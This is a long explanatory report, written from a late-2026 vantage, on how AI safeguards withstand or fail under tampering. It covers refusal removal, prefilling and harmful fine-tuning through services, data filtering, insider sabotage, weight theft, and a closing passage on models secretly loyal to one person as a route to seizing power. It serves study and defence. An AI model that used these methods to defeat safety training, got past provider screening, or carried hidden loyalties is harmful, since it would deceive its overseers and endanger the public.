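These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. When they used separate requests to choose a single version in advance, SEAM still gave harmful answers to 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench ones. TAR resisted much better, giving harmful answers to 6% and 30%. Prefilling alone raised the rate of harmful answers by less than ten percentage points on either defended model, far less than it achieved on GLM-5.3. However, they used the same opening phrase for every request, and a more carefully chosen one might work better.

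SEAM fails here because abliteration doesn't use the gradient that SEAM has booby-trapped. To address this, Kuo and colleagues proposed including abliteration among the simulated attacks during training. This cut the success rates of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10% to 20%. But the whole approach requires the developer to think of each kind of attack before release.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested attacks that leave the weights unchanged. The attacker either combined malicious standing instructions with a prefilled answer or deleted the refusal direction from the activations while the model ran. The three targets were a small model whose developers had built safety into its earliest training, a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard, and Qwen3.5-9B. The attacks substantially increased harmful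 answers. A safeguard triggered by further training doesn't activate against these attacks because they involve no training.

### Leaving the material out

Abliteration and short fine-tuning runs work because the model has already learned the answer. In principle, neither can recover something the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what the researchers had removed from their training data.

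The filter had two stages. In the first, another language model listed technical terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A simple search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The stricter version of the filter used less computation and removed every flagged document. In the other version, for the last part of training, a small classifier read the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

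The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the same kind of documents the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking withstood. Training on harmless text from Wikipedia didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

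The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing facts in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models could answer well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, apparently because it interferes with how a model processes the subject as well as what it remembers. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the abstract was also in the prompt.

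How much this failure matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give the model a paper can also read the paper. But the model may explain it, combine it with others or spot a mistake in a plan. Casper and colleagues suggest that an ignorant model with a search engine might be less useful than a knowledgeable one, because human experts are better than novices at searching for information in their own field. They say they know of no direct test of this in large models.

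Filtering also seems to work only for removing knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in how much a model has to know. Modifying a virus requires details that appear in a small share of documents, but writing a threatening letter requires no rare facts.

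Their tests also have limits. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers had to remove the questions that models could guess. The models had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. The tests also measured harmless knowledge that goes along with dangerous expertise, and nobody checked whether a filtered model would fail to help with a real weapon.

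### Does filtering work better in larger models?

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This lets a developer keep an article on farming but drop its one sentence about a disease. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to do anything dangerous. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with the size of the model.

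The factor of 7,000 describes how little the model learned, and an attacker would not need 7,000 times the resources. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model protected by RMU, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, although the two studies used different subjects, models and defences.

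OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were more disappointing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cut, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

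This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset still leaves the model plenty to learn from, especially when the same fact appears in many documents. The comparison is also loose, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in more than their biology data, while O'Brien and colleagues changed only the filter. But it shows that a developer can truthfully report having filtered its data and still release a model that knows the subject well. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell thorough filtering from light filtering.

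### One model with removable parts

Filtering information about viruses out of a model's training data makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, who have good reasons to ask about it. The developer could train a second model on the full data, but training a large model twice is extremely expensive.

Researchers at the company AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere have proposed a way to get several models from one training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. The output of that part of the layer is

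h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the list of activations that enters. E₁ is the core, which is always on (m₁ = 1). E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is on and the training program always updates it. The program updates the core only some of the time, in the main experiment with a probability of one half. The specialised knowledge therefore collects mostly in the module, and deleting the module removes it.

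The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching modules on and off gave nearly the same results as five separately filtered models, using about as much compute as training one. Four modules can be combined in 16 ways, so a developer could in theory give a hospital the virology module and a power company the nuclear one. An earlier version of the idea was much less efficient. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a model trained this way was about as good as a weakly filtered one 20% of the way through its training.

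Deleting modules worked better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, so the filter let much of the sensitive text through. The filtered models predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The modular model, with the modules for those subjects deleted, did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60%, and part of its remaining ability was presumably general skill with language. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it seems to also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. This could matter a great deal because no developer can label the whole internet correctly.

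For an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules from the file, because anyone could switch disabled modules back on. It is unclear how well the remaining model would resist a serious attacker. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 0.5 million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and expect a larger attack to recover some of the ability. They tested models of up to 5 billion weights and didn't study the effect of training the model to follow instructions afterwards.

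### Why hacking is harder to leave out

The evidence for filtering comes mostly from biology and medicine, but the open models that caused alarm in 2026 were good at hacking, where filtering is likely to work less well. Knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily is specialised, and a model can do most of what people pay for without it. But finding a security flaw mainly requires reading code, working out what it does and spotting the programmer's mistakes. A model needs the same skills to program well, which is one of the main uses of these models.

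If a developer removed every article about exploits from the training data, the model would lose known tricks and some terminology, but it could still reason about how a program handles memory and look up the tricks. Filtering documents also doesn't affect what a model learns by practice, as GLM-5.3 did.

Roland and colleagues included a cybersecurity module, and it could be removed cleanly. However, they measured how well the model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers, which is very different from being able to break into a computer. They acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. Casper and colleagues treat the problem of offensive and defensive hacking as open.

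### Would a longer attack cost much more?

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps, which makes it easy to mistake a large number for a large obstacle. As an illustration, suppose that one step takes one second on a processor that rents for $3 an hour. The cost in dollars is

cost = steps × 1 second × $3 ÷ 3,600 seconds

One hundred steps cost about 8 cents. If a new defence were a hundred times stronger, so that the attacker needed 10,000 steps, the attack would still cost only about $8 and take just under three hours.

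Actual costs are higher but still low. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or about $100 at the same rate. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone with the equipment and knowledge to run 100 steps can almost certainly run more.

The attack would cost more on a larger model. GLM-5.2 has about 109 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so if the cost per step grew in proportion, the same attack would cost about $11,000. This estimate is probably too high, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. It also assumes that the number of steps would stay the same. As with removing GLM-5.3's refusals, an attacker would have to pay only once.

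The need for skill is a fairly weak barrier to tampering. An attacker has to set up the training, find settings that work and notice if the training has damaged the model's general abilities. But the software is free and well documented, and ordinary training programs were enough to defeat TAR's safeguards.

Data could be a more serious obstacle. Unlike removing refusals, restoring knowledge of a whole field takes a large collection of accurate text. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection, and note that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. They suggest that collecting good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to collect. But much of the relevant biology is in published papers, and nobody has measured how carefully an attacker would have to choose them. Casper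 and colleagues also think it is unclear whether the need for data would hold attackers back much.

If keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model works as a safeguard, it would mostly stop the people who most need the model's help. A novice who wants to learn how to make a pathogen can't easily judge which papers to give the model or whether a protocol is correct. A trained virologist could, but has less to gain from the model. The danger is that a virologist, or a well-funded group that employs one, restores the missing knowledge and then publishes the weights for everyone else.

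## What can a customer of a fine-tuning service do without holding the weights?

A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights, but only through training that the provider runs on its own machines. The provider can therefore see every example the customer submits and every answer the finished model gives. Unlike someone who has downloaded the weights, a customer who wants to misuse the model has to hide the misuse from the provider.

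In OpenAI's service, which follows the usual sequence, the customer chooses a base model, uploads a file of at least ten example conversations and starts a job that takes minutes or hours. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, 50 to 100 examples are often enough to see an improvement. When the job finishes, the customer gets the name of the new model and can send requests to it as to any other. Google's service is similar. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer can set the number of passes over the data, the size of the training steps and the size of the adapter, a small trainable add-on to the original weights.

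| Step | What the customer controls | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The training data | Turn the customer away; keep a copy of the data |
| Screening | Nothing | Reject the job |
| Training | The base model and a few settings | Limit the settings; add safety examples |
| Testing | Any extra tests the customer wants to run | Refuse to deploy the model |
| Hosting | Which version to use | Keep the weights; delete the model |
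| Use | The prompts | Filter and log the conversations; close the account |

### Screening the data and testing the result

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its cloud business, Azure. In March 2025, it was automatically scanning customers' training data and failing any job with harmful content above a set level of severity. Microsoft told the customer which kinds of harm the scan had found and did not charge for the failed job. If the data passed, Microsoft tested the trained model before the customer could deploy it.

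OpenAI tests each finished fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content and "illicit" advice, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. There is no separate category for hacking or biological weapons, so advice on either would presumably count as illicit. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the pass thresholds, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how strict the tests are.

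Davies and colleagues showed in 2025 that screening examples one at a time has limits, according to *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025). Testing the finished model might catch what the screening missed, but only if the test prompts bring out the behaviour. The same paper warns that a tuned model may seem harmless throughout evaluation and still contain a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

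The tests are also noisy. A model's answers vary from run to run, and two training jobs on the same data can produce slightly different models, so a model near the threshold might pass on one attempt and fail on the next. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 tuned versions of two base models to check whether safety measurements were repeatable enough to compare models.

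Honest customers' models can fail safety evaluations too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer complained that a dataset about planning data analysis had once produced a passing model but now produced a failing one with the same settings. The reply treated the failure as a fault and mentioned an update to prevent it.

False alarms limit how strict a provider's tests can be. Suppose a service handles 10,000 jobs, one of them malicious, and its tests wrongly fail 1% of the honest ones. The provider would block about 100 honest jobs to catch at most one malicious one. Staff could review the failed jobs, but that costs money, and they would have to recognise the malicious one.

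Unlike the developer of an open model, the provider can act after the attacker. It can mix safety examples into the customer's data, or repair the model once the customer's training is over. Someone who retrains a downloaded model would skip these steps. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) proposes repairing the model with a single safety example, and notes that an earlier method, Lisa, needs large curated datasets and a lot of computation.

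### Training on answers and training on a reward

Most customers supply example answers, and the training makes those answers more likely. If x is a prompt, y* the customer's answer and p_θ(y* | x) the probability that a model with weights θ gives that answer, the training looks for weights that minimise

−log p_θ(y* | x)

averaged over all the examples. Some services also offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies prompts and a way to score answers. The model writes its own answers, and the training looks for weights that maximise the average score:

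E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from p_θ(· | x)

Here r is the customer's scoring rule, which OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* calls a grader. For example, a law firm that wants a model to find relevant passages in old cases could write hundreds of correct answers or a program that checks whether the model found the right passages. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, reinforcement fine-tuning suits tasks where good strategies are not obvious and the model benefits from exploring.

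A provider can screen answers supplied by a customer by reading them, since they show what the model is going to learn. If the customer supplies a reward instead, the prompts may look ordinary because the customer's aim is in the scoring rule, so the provider also has to inspect the rule and the answers the model writes during training. The provider has access to those answers because the model writes them on its machines, but there may be a great many to check.

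Reinforcement fine-tuning might also be better at adding abilities. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting the model practise, and a customer with a suitable scoring rule could in principle try the same on a smaller scale. The customer would still need realistic practice tasks, and a provider that looked would easily notice a long run of them.

Some services leave more of the process to the customer. With Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, customers supply their own data, training code and rewards, and use the company's machines for the heavy computation, according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). This is convenient for researchers, but a provider that receives only reward scores, and not the program that produced them, has less evidence of what the customer is training for.

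### How well attacks have worked

In the first widely noticed result, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of $0.20, and it began to comply with many kinds of harmful request. Stanford's institute for AI research and policy, HAI (2024), points out that the examples did not cover the specific tasks the model then helped with, such as writing malware. The training seems to have weakened refusals in general, so that the model used knowledge from its earlier training.

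In February 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku). FAR.AI also tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Before fine-tuning, the four models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score on the StrongREJECT benchmark was 6%. After fine-tuning, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

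The three closed models ended up about as compliant as the open one, despite any screening by their providers. Google's service did not block harmful training data. OpenAI's did, but the researchers got past it. Anthropic's screen was stricter and appeared to stop the data that had worked on OpenAI's, but a second attempt succeeded.

Murphy and colleagues also tried a dozen jailbreak prompts on the same models. Most made the answers somewhat more harmful, but far less so than fine-tuning did. A high score doesn't always mean the answers are useful. One tuned version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were much worse. The researchers read answers from the version they reported and found them typically detailed.

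Murphy and colleagues wrote that the providers "barely seem to be even trying" to defend these models. They said a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks, although they knew of no way to guarantee safety against more sophisticated ones. The results therefore show how easily customers could remove the built-in safeguards in early 2025, but they are weaker evidence of what an attacker could do against a provider that used every step in the table.

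Cost was never much of an obstacle. OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4o, according to *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), which studies how customers might weaken GPT models through the official service. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, far more text than the ten examples used in 2023.

A fine-tuning service can also leak information about the original model. During training it may report the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the customer's examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research that used these losses to improve prompt-injection attacks, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. The losses give the customer a little of the guidance that someone who downloads a model can get from its gradients. An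 attacker could use the resulting prompts against people who have nothing to do with the fine-tuned model. A provider could report the losses less precisely, but honest customers use them to tell whether their training is working.

### Which models customers can tune in late 2026

Customers can fine-tune fewer of the leading models than in 2025. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and since 2 July it has shut out organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs. Tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working eight days later, on 14 January, when OpenAI retires their base models.

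There is little sign that the closure was a response to the attacks. Sawers (2026), on the blog of the software company Tessl, links it to newer models that need less fine-tuning to do what businesses want. The closure still affects security, because an attacker now needs an account with a recent history of using tuned models. To have one, the attacker must have planned months ahead or taken over somebody else's account.

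Microsoft announced on its blog in February 2026 that current customers would have more time to fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Both models date from 2024 and are far behind the current ones.

Anthropic offered fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and only for Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model of that generation. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), this was the only managed fine-tuning service for any Claude model when it opened to all customers in November 2024. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed no other Claude model, and it listed Claude 3 Haiku in only one US region. But customers could no longer start new fine-tuning jobs by then, because the model had become a "legacy" one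 on AWS on 10 March 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which gives its retirement date there as 10 September.

Google, by contrast, has been adding fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce fine-tuning on example answers for Gemini 3.5 Flash and two smaller models on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. These are all fast, cheaper models. The October and November notes don't mention fine-tuning for Gemini 4, Google's most capable family. Reinforcement fine-tuning is available for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite.

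Other companies tune open-weight models for customers. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, for example, tunes models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and customers own the result. An attacker who used such a service would avoid running a large server but would lose the secrecy of working alone. If the company refused, the attacker could still download the weights, so screening at these services is useful mainly against people who lack the skill or hardware to tune a model themselves.

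The guides from OpenAI and Google do not list an identity check among the steps for starting a fine-tuning job, though either company may check customers when they open an account. Google does vet the users of some permissive models, such as a version of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity that is available only to organisations on an approved list. Anthropic has a verification programme for organisations that want to use Claude for such work. A customer who trained away a model's refusals could get a similarly permissive model without the vetting, if the provider's screening and tests failed to stop it.

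### Can a customer change the activations?

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations indirectly, by changing its weights. But neither OpenAI's nor Google's service has a setting for activation steering. Customers of these services can't use abliteration either, because they can't read the activations or edit the weights directly.

At least one company has sold steering. In December 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire opened Ember, a hosted service that let customers turn features inside Meta's Llama models up or down. Those models' weights were public, so a skilled customer could have done the same to a downloaded copy. A steering service for a leading closed model would be a bigger step, because customers can't download its weights. Its provider would need new checks, since there would be no training data to screen and a customer could change the setting with each request.

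### Do the layers fail together?

In a fine-tuning service, the model's built-in safeguards are one layer of protection among several. How much the other layers add depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose that the data screening, the test of the finished model and the output filter each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that an attack gets past all three is

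0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. If the later layers miss exactly the attacks that the first one misses, the chance is still one in ten, and the provider has gained nothing from them.

Murphy and colleagues' results mostly reflect missing safeguards. Google wasn't blocking harmful data, and a simple output filter would have caught the harmful answers from all three closed models. Adding these safeguards would probably have helped a lot against those particular attacks.

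More worrying evidence comes from 2024, when Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on disguised material. They reported that the resulting model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and that the attack got past data inspection, safety tests, and input and output filters. These defences all depend on recognising harmful text, so a disguise that defeats one may defeat the others. The result is more than two years old and providers may have found ways to catch that attack, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* still lists such disguises among the main threats to commercial services in 2026.

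Account bans fail differently, because a provider can act on patterns in a customer's behaviour even if it can't read every message. Since November 2026 Google Cloud has let companies that resell Gemini attach an anonymous identifier to each of their users, so that Google can trace a violation to one person without suspending everyone behind the same account. Bans help most against misuse that takes a long time. A ban cuts off someone who needs thousands of requests to break into a network, but it may come too late to stop someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen.

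Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base model would also add a defense that doesn't depend on spotting harmful text. A disguised dataset might remove the model's refusals, but it would probably not restore the missing knowledge. Providers could offer this model for fine-tuning and keep the full version for customers they have vetted.

Even tamper-resistant training may be more useful here than in an open release, because a provider can cap the number of training passes, the size of the steps and the size of the adapter, which keeps customers close to the attacks it has prepared for. If its screening works even moderately well, only a small share of the examples will be harmful. The weak attack in *TamperBench* has roughly these conditions, and Booster worked much better against it on one model than on another. Results that uneven wouldn't justify dropping the other layers of defence,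 but a provider can test tamper-resistant training on its own model under the limits it imposes.

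## What can staff, intruders and thieves do to a closed model?

The provider can inspect a fine-tuning customer's data and close the account. The provider's own staff are harder to guard against, because some of them need access to the weights to do their jobs. An intruder who takes over one of those employees' accounts gets the same access.

People with this access can steal the model's weights or sabotage the model. Copying the weights out of the company gives a thief the same access as someone who has downloaded an open model, while sabotage changes the model that everybody else uses. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for lawmakers, lists both as critical safety incidents.

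A thief has to move a very large file across the company's network, but after that the original model works as before and the harm happens elsewhere. A saboteur may only have to alter a few lines of code or some of the training data, but the change has to go unnoticed for as long as the saboteur wants it to work.

### Who can do what inside a developer

Four powers matter most: reading the weights, starting a training run, replacing the model that customers use, and changing its system prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer's software places before every conversation. Companies divide these powers differently, but a company with reasonable controls might do it like this:

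| Role | Read the weights | Start a training run | Replace the live model | Change the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales or legal staff | No | No | No | No |
| Researcher | Through tools, or directly on request | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer who trains the main models | Often | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer who runs the live service | On request | No | Yes, with approval | Yes, with approval |
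| Product staff | No | No | No | Yes, with approval |
| Administrator of the permission system | Could grant themselves access | Could grant themselves access | Could grant themselves access | Could grant themselves access |
| Contractor who writes training examples | No | No | No | No |

Few people who work with a model every day need to copy its weights. A researcher can use a tool that loads the weights on a protected machine and returns only the results. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to give its researchers such tools and to replace permanent access to the weights with temporary access, according to its record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). It also planned to add fake weight files that would set off an alarm if anyone opened them.

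These measures do less against sabotage, because a person who can start a training run can change the weights without reading them. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. ByteDance said its commercial models were unaffected, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

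The best-known unauthorised changes to a live AI system involved only the system prompt. In February 2025 users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. On 14 May someone altered the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said this person had got around its code review. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

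Neither change altered Grok's weights, so xAI only had to restore the old text. White-box robustness would have made no difference, because Grok was following its instructions, as xAI had trained it to do. Users noticed the May change within hours because it was crude. An instruction to speak slightly better of one company's products might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### How hard is it to steal the weights?

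The usual framework for weight theft comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 methods of reaching a model's weights. An attacker might run malicious code on the company's machines, steal a password, break into a building, corrupt a supplier's software, or bribe or threaten an employee. RAND included a method if it found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely in the near future, or if several of them vouched for non-public cases.

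RAND then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop. The last column gives RAND's rough guide to the effort such an attacker could put into one operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
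| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND concluded that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would require help from governments' national security agencies. The scheme is based on expert judgement. The scores for how easily each attacker could use each route are rough averages, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes.

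The levels also cover only theft and copying, because RAND deliberately left a model's integrity out of its study. Many of the same controls would keep out an intruder who wants to change the weights. But a company could reach level 4 and still be unable to stop one trusted engineer from secretly adding something to a training run.

The thief's biggest practical problem is the size of the file. Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data in 2025 as a control particularly suited to protecting weights. The time needed to copy a file is

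time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

Copying a closed model as large as GLM-5.2 (1.51 terabytes) would take about three and a half hours at a billion bits per second. If the company limited outgoing traffic to ten million bits per second, the copy would take two weeks, during which somebody might notice. A thief could halve the copying time by first compressing the weights to one byte each.

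The same limit barely affects a saboteur. The small update files that Hu and colleagues made for GPT-3 were 35 megabytes each, and one would take 28 seconds to move at the slower speed. The saboteur would also be sending the file into the company, which a limit on outgoing data doesn't cover.

### Where the leading developers stand

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its model weights. A second employee must approve each request for access, staff computers run only approved software, and the most powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour. Anthropic designed these protections to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, such as cybercriminals and corporate spies. They are part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it applies to models that could seriously help with the threats it prioritizes, such as biological weapons.

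The standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders" or states with novel attack methods. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill, as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not promise to stop the employees best placed to steal or alter a model, although the approval rule still applies to them. Before May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

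Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026, repeated these exclusions and added that no leading developer could yet stop such attackers. According to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company expects the problem to grow because it is using more data centres, some with weaker security than others, and because AI is helping attackers faster than it is helping defenders. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as its models become harder to misuse or imitate through the normal service. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of its ten controls, which protects it from attackers but prevents outsiders from judging how well those controls work.

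On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3 (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but Anthropic had already said it could not promise to stop state hackers. Level 3 is also supposed to stop insiders, but Anthropic's own security standard doesn't cover many of them.

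Neither company immediately answered Reuters, which could not verify the report. In its fullest public account of its own controls, from June 2024, OpenAI said it required several people to approve access to stored weights and restricted outgoing traffic, but it did not rate itself on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses the scale, recommending level 2 for models that could substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research.

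A developer's security also depends on the companies whose machines it uses. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a model's weights are at most as secure as the cloud provider that hosts them. Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a weakness at any of them could put Claude's weights at risk.

Anthropic's plans go further than its current standard. In October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security to measure how much this would slow its staff down. It had put little work into the physical side, such as guards and locked rooms. In May it had doubted that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. *Anthropic's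 RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, welcomes the roadmap and the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### What thieves have taken so far

RAND counted one certain leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably a second. It cites Meta's first Llama model, which appeared on a public forum in March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. It also cites a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had given a copy to outsiders, so better protection of its own network would not have helped.

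In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. He pasted the text into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. Limits on outgoing data would probably not have caught files that small. RAND points out that an engineer could memorize a model's design, but not a trillion weights.

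The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, September 2026) describes a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. Breaking into a chat service does not necessarily give anyone the model's weights, because a company can keep them separate from the service.

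In April 2026, people working for outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. The key worked for about two weeks, until Anthropic found out and shut it off within 90 minutes. The intruders gained black-box access but reached no weights or customer data. Black-box access to a restricted model may be all that many criminals want.

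A mistake at Anthropic gave far more people access to its models without bioweapon filters. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any conversations in the systems Anthropic used to collect human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of people with this access at about 50,000, and outside companies had vetted them. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

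These cases don't show how often thieves succeed, because a state that had copied a leading model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might not know about it.

### A model that secretly serves one person

The most serious form of sabotage would be to train a model that seems to serve everyone but secretly works for one person or group. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes this risk. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or expose the plan. If AI systems did much of that work, a person who controlled the systems' loyalty would need far fewer people. If AI also built the next generation of models, a loyal model could make its successors loyal to the same person. A rogue engineer might build in such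 a loyalty, but a company's chief executive could do it more easily.

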